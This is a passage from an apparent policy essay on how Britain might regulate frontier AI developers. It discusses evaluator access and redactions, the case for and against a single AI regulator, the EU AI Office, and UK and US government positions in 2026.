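But METR has less power than a bank examiner. An examiner keeps most findings confidential, but the agency behind the examiner can order the bank to change. METR can publish many of its findings but cannot order anything. If an evaluator can only publish, a developer's right to redact matters a great deal. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration of AI research. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the business committee, raised the redactions with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November and published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy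 Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and had gathered from some in the industry that governments needed to intervene.

Even bank examiners can get too close to the banks they supervise. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. He found that its examiners had often deferred to the banks they worked in. One person he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks. AI evaluators are in a weaker position, because the developer can decline to renew their access.

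Parliament could fix part of this with a modest law. A British bank's auditors have to tell the financial regulators about certain serious problems, even though the bank chooses and pays them. The law could put embedded evaluators under the same duty and let them send a public body whatever the developer had removed from the published version. Parliament would first have to choose that body, and there is currently no obvious candidate with the power to act on the reports.

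### The case for a single regulator

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for Parliament to create a single, independent statutory body to oversee AI. The body would monitor AI harms, take complaints, write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. It could also pull systems off the market, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, had proposed a similar watchdog less than two weeks earlier. It wanted the body to have adequate funding, answer to Parliament and be independent of government and industry, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

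The committee's system would sort AI by risk, Rijo writes. Software that helps someone shop or plan a party would face light requirements. A system with a high risk of harming human rights would need prior approval. Parliament would ban some uses altogether, along with "very powerful AI systems" that might cause widespread and very serious harm, including those able to escape human control.

That ban is the committee's most direct measure against catastrophic risk, and it would be very hard to apply. Somebody would have to decide whether a particular model could escape control, perhaps while the developer insisted it could not. That decision would depend on the sort of testing the AI Security Institute does, so the regulator would need the institute's staff or equally capable people.

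Baroness Chakrabarti argued at the February hearing that nobody would dream of doing without a medicines regulator, even though medicines also raise questions of privacy and human rights that other bodies handle. In Britain, the medicines regulator deals with the company that makes a drug, while other bodies oversee the doctors who prescribe it and the hospitals that store it. An AI regulator could deal with developers in the same way, leaving the FCA to supervise banks that use AI and the health regulators to supervise hospitals that do.

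It is a less useful guide to how approval would work, because a frontier model has no single purpose to test. The regulator would probably have to ask whether the developer had ruled out a short list of catastrophic abilities and accept that it could not assess everything else.

The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is the nearest thing to a working regulator for frontier models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

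On paper, then, the office meets the first three conditions for models on sale in Europe, but its staffing is less impressive. The Commission said the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them promote AI research, help companies or coordinate the rest of the AI Act. Britain's institute has nearly as many people working on the technical questions alone.

The office may also come under political pressure, because the Commission both regulates American developers and negotiates trade with the American government. Four months of enforcement is too little to show whether the office would withdraw a popular model if Washington objected.

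### Objections to a new regulator

The British government originally objected that a new AI regulator would duplicate the work of existing ones. The hypothetical insurer in the 2023 white paper already had to consider four kinds of law, and a new regulator would add a fifth. This is a good objection to the Joint Committee's proposal, which would cover recruitment software and police cameras as well as frontier models. The ICO and the EHRC already work on the first two, and the new body might spend its first years arguing with them over who does what. A regulator for a handful of developers would overlap far less with existing regulators, because nobody else in Britain regulates how those developers train models or use them internally.

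A new regulator would also need experts, who are scarce. If it hired 50 people who could test frontier models, many would probably come from the AI Security Institute or from Ofcom's team of 60, which would not add to the country's supply of experts. Parliament could avoid this by building the regulator around the institute, but the institute would then lose some of its friendly relations with developers. Like pilots who report safety problems to NASA, developers are more open with a body that doesn't regulate them. Paying for the regulator would be easier. If it cost £100 million a year and ten developers shared the bill equally, each would pay £10 million, a minor expense for companies of this size.

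Regulatory capture is the hardest objection for supporters of a single AI regulator to answer. A regulator that oversaw only ten companies would get to know them very well, and its staff would see them as likely future employers. Supporters can reply that existing regulators depend on the same companies for information, and that a specialist body would at least know enough to argue with them. The risk would fall slightly if the regulator published its assessments and its officials had to wait before joining a developer.

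When several bodies share oversight, one can act without waiting for another. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI well before the FTC confirmed that it was investigating. If a single agency had held all the power and been captured by the industry, perhaps nobody would have written. So a new regulator should add to other bodies' powers rather than replace them.

Regulators worry that an AI regulator would be too distant from the sectors, since people who test models for hacking ability may know little about lending or nursing. The medicines model largely deals with this, as long as the AI regulator and the sector regulators share information. The AI regulator needs to tell the hospital's regulator about any fault it finds, and vice versa.

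A new regulator would also take time to set up. Ofcom was already large and experienced when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, yet it could not enforce the first main duties until March 2025. A new body would probably take longer, and AI models would improve a great deal in the meantime. This delay is the best argument for starting with an office inside an existing agency, even for someone who wants a separate regulator eventually.

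These objections are strong against a regulator for all AI but much weaker against a small one for the largest developers. Most of the powers that smaller regulator would need could instead go to an existing body. Several of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified in November are missing powers, such as statutory access to models and the ability to halt deployment. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm. It insists that government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, and ministers would keep that responsibility whichever regulator was chosen.

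### Where governments stand

The British government has not committed to a regulator of any kind. In September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 17 November.

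In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". His speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), began with the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until it appointed inspectors to enforce them, only four for thousands of mills. The minister used this example to argue that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The inspectors could also enter a mill without the owner's permission and punish offences themselves, powers that the AI Security Institute lacks.

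The government's most concrete plans involve its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government is exploring how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control, and how companies could report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). These plans would extend an existing regime, so they could be quicker than a separate AI bill. A reporting duty would have mattered in May 2026 if it had covered developers as well as the utilities, but the government has not settled the details.

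On 30 November Burnham set out four principles for international talks. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, should check that developers manage the risks. Finally, AI should serve good ends. Burnham did not say who would enforce these principles in Britain.

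International agreement will be difficult without the United States. In a speech to the United Nations in September, Burnham offered to be an "honest broker" on global standards. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The White House also recommended in March that Congress create no new federal body for AI rules. In practice, it has relied on voluntary testing, informal requests and the threat of export controls.

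Some members of Congress want firmer powers, and they have mostly proposed giving them to existing departments. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The "kill switch" bill that House members proposed in July 2026 would instead rely on the Department of Homeland Security. Congress has not passed either proposal.
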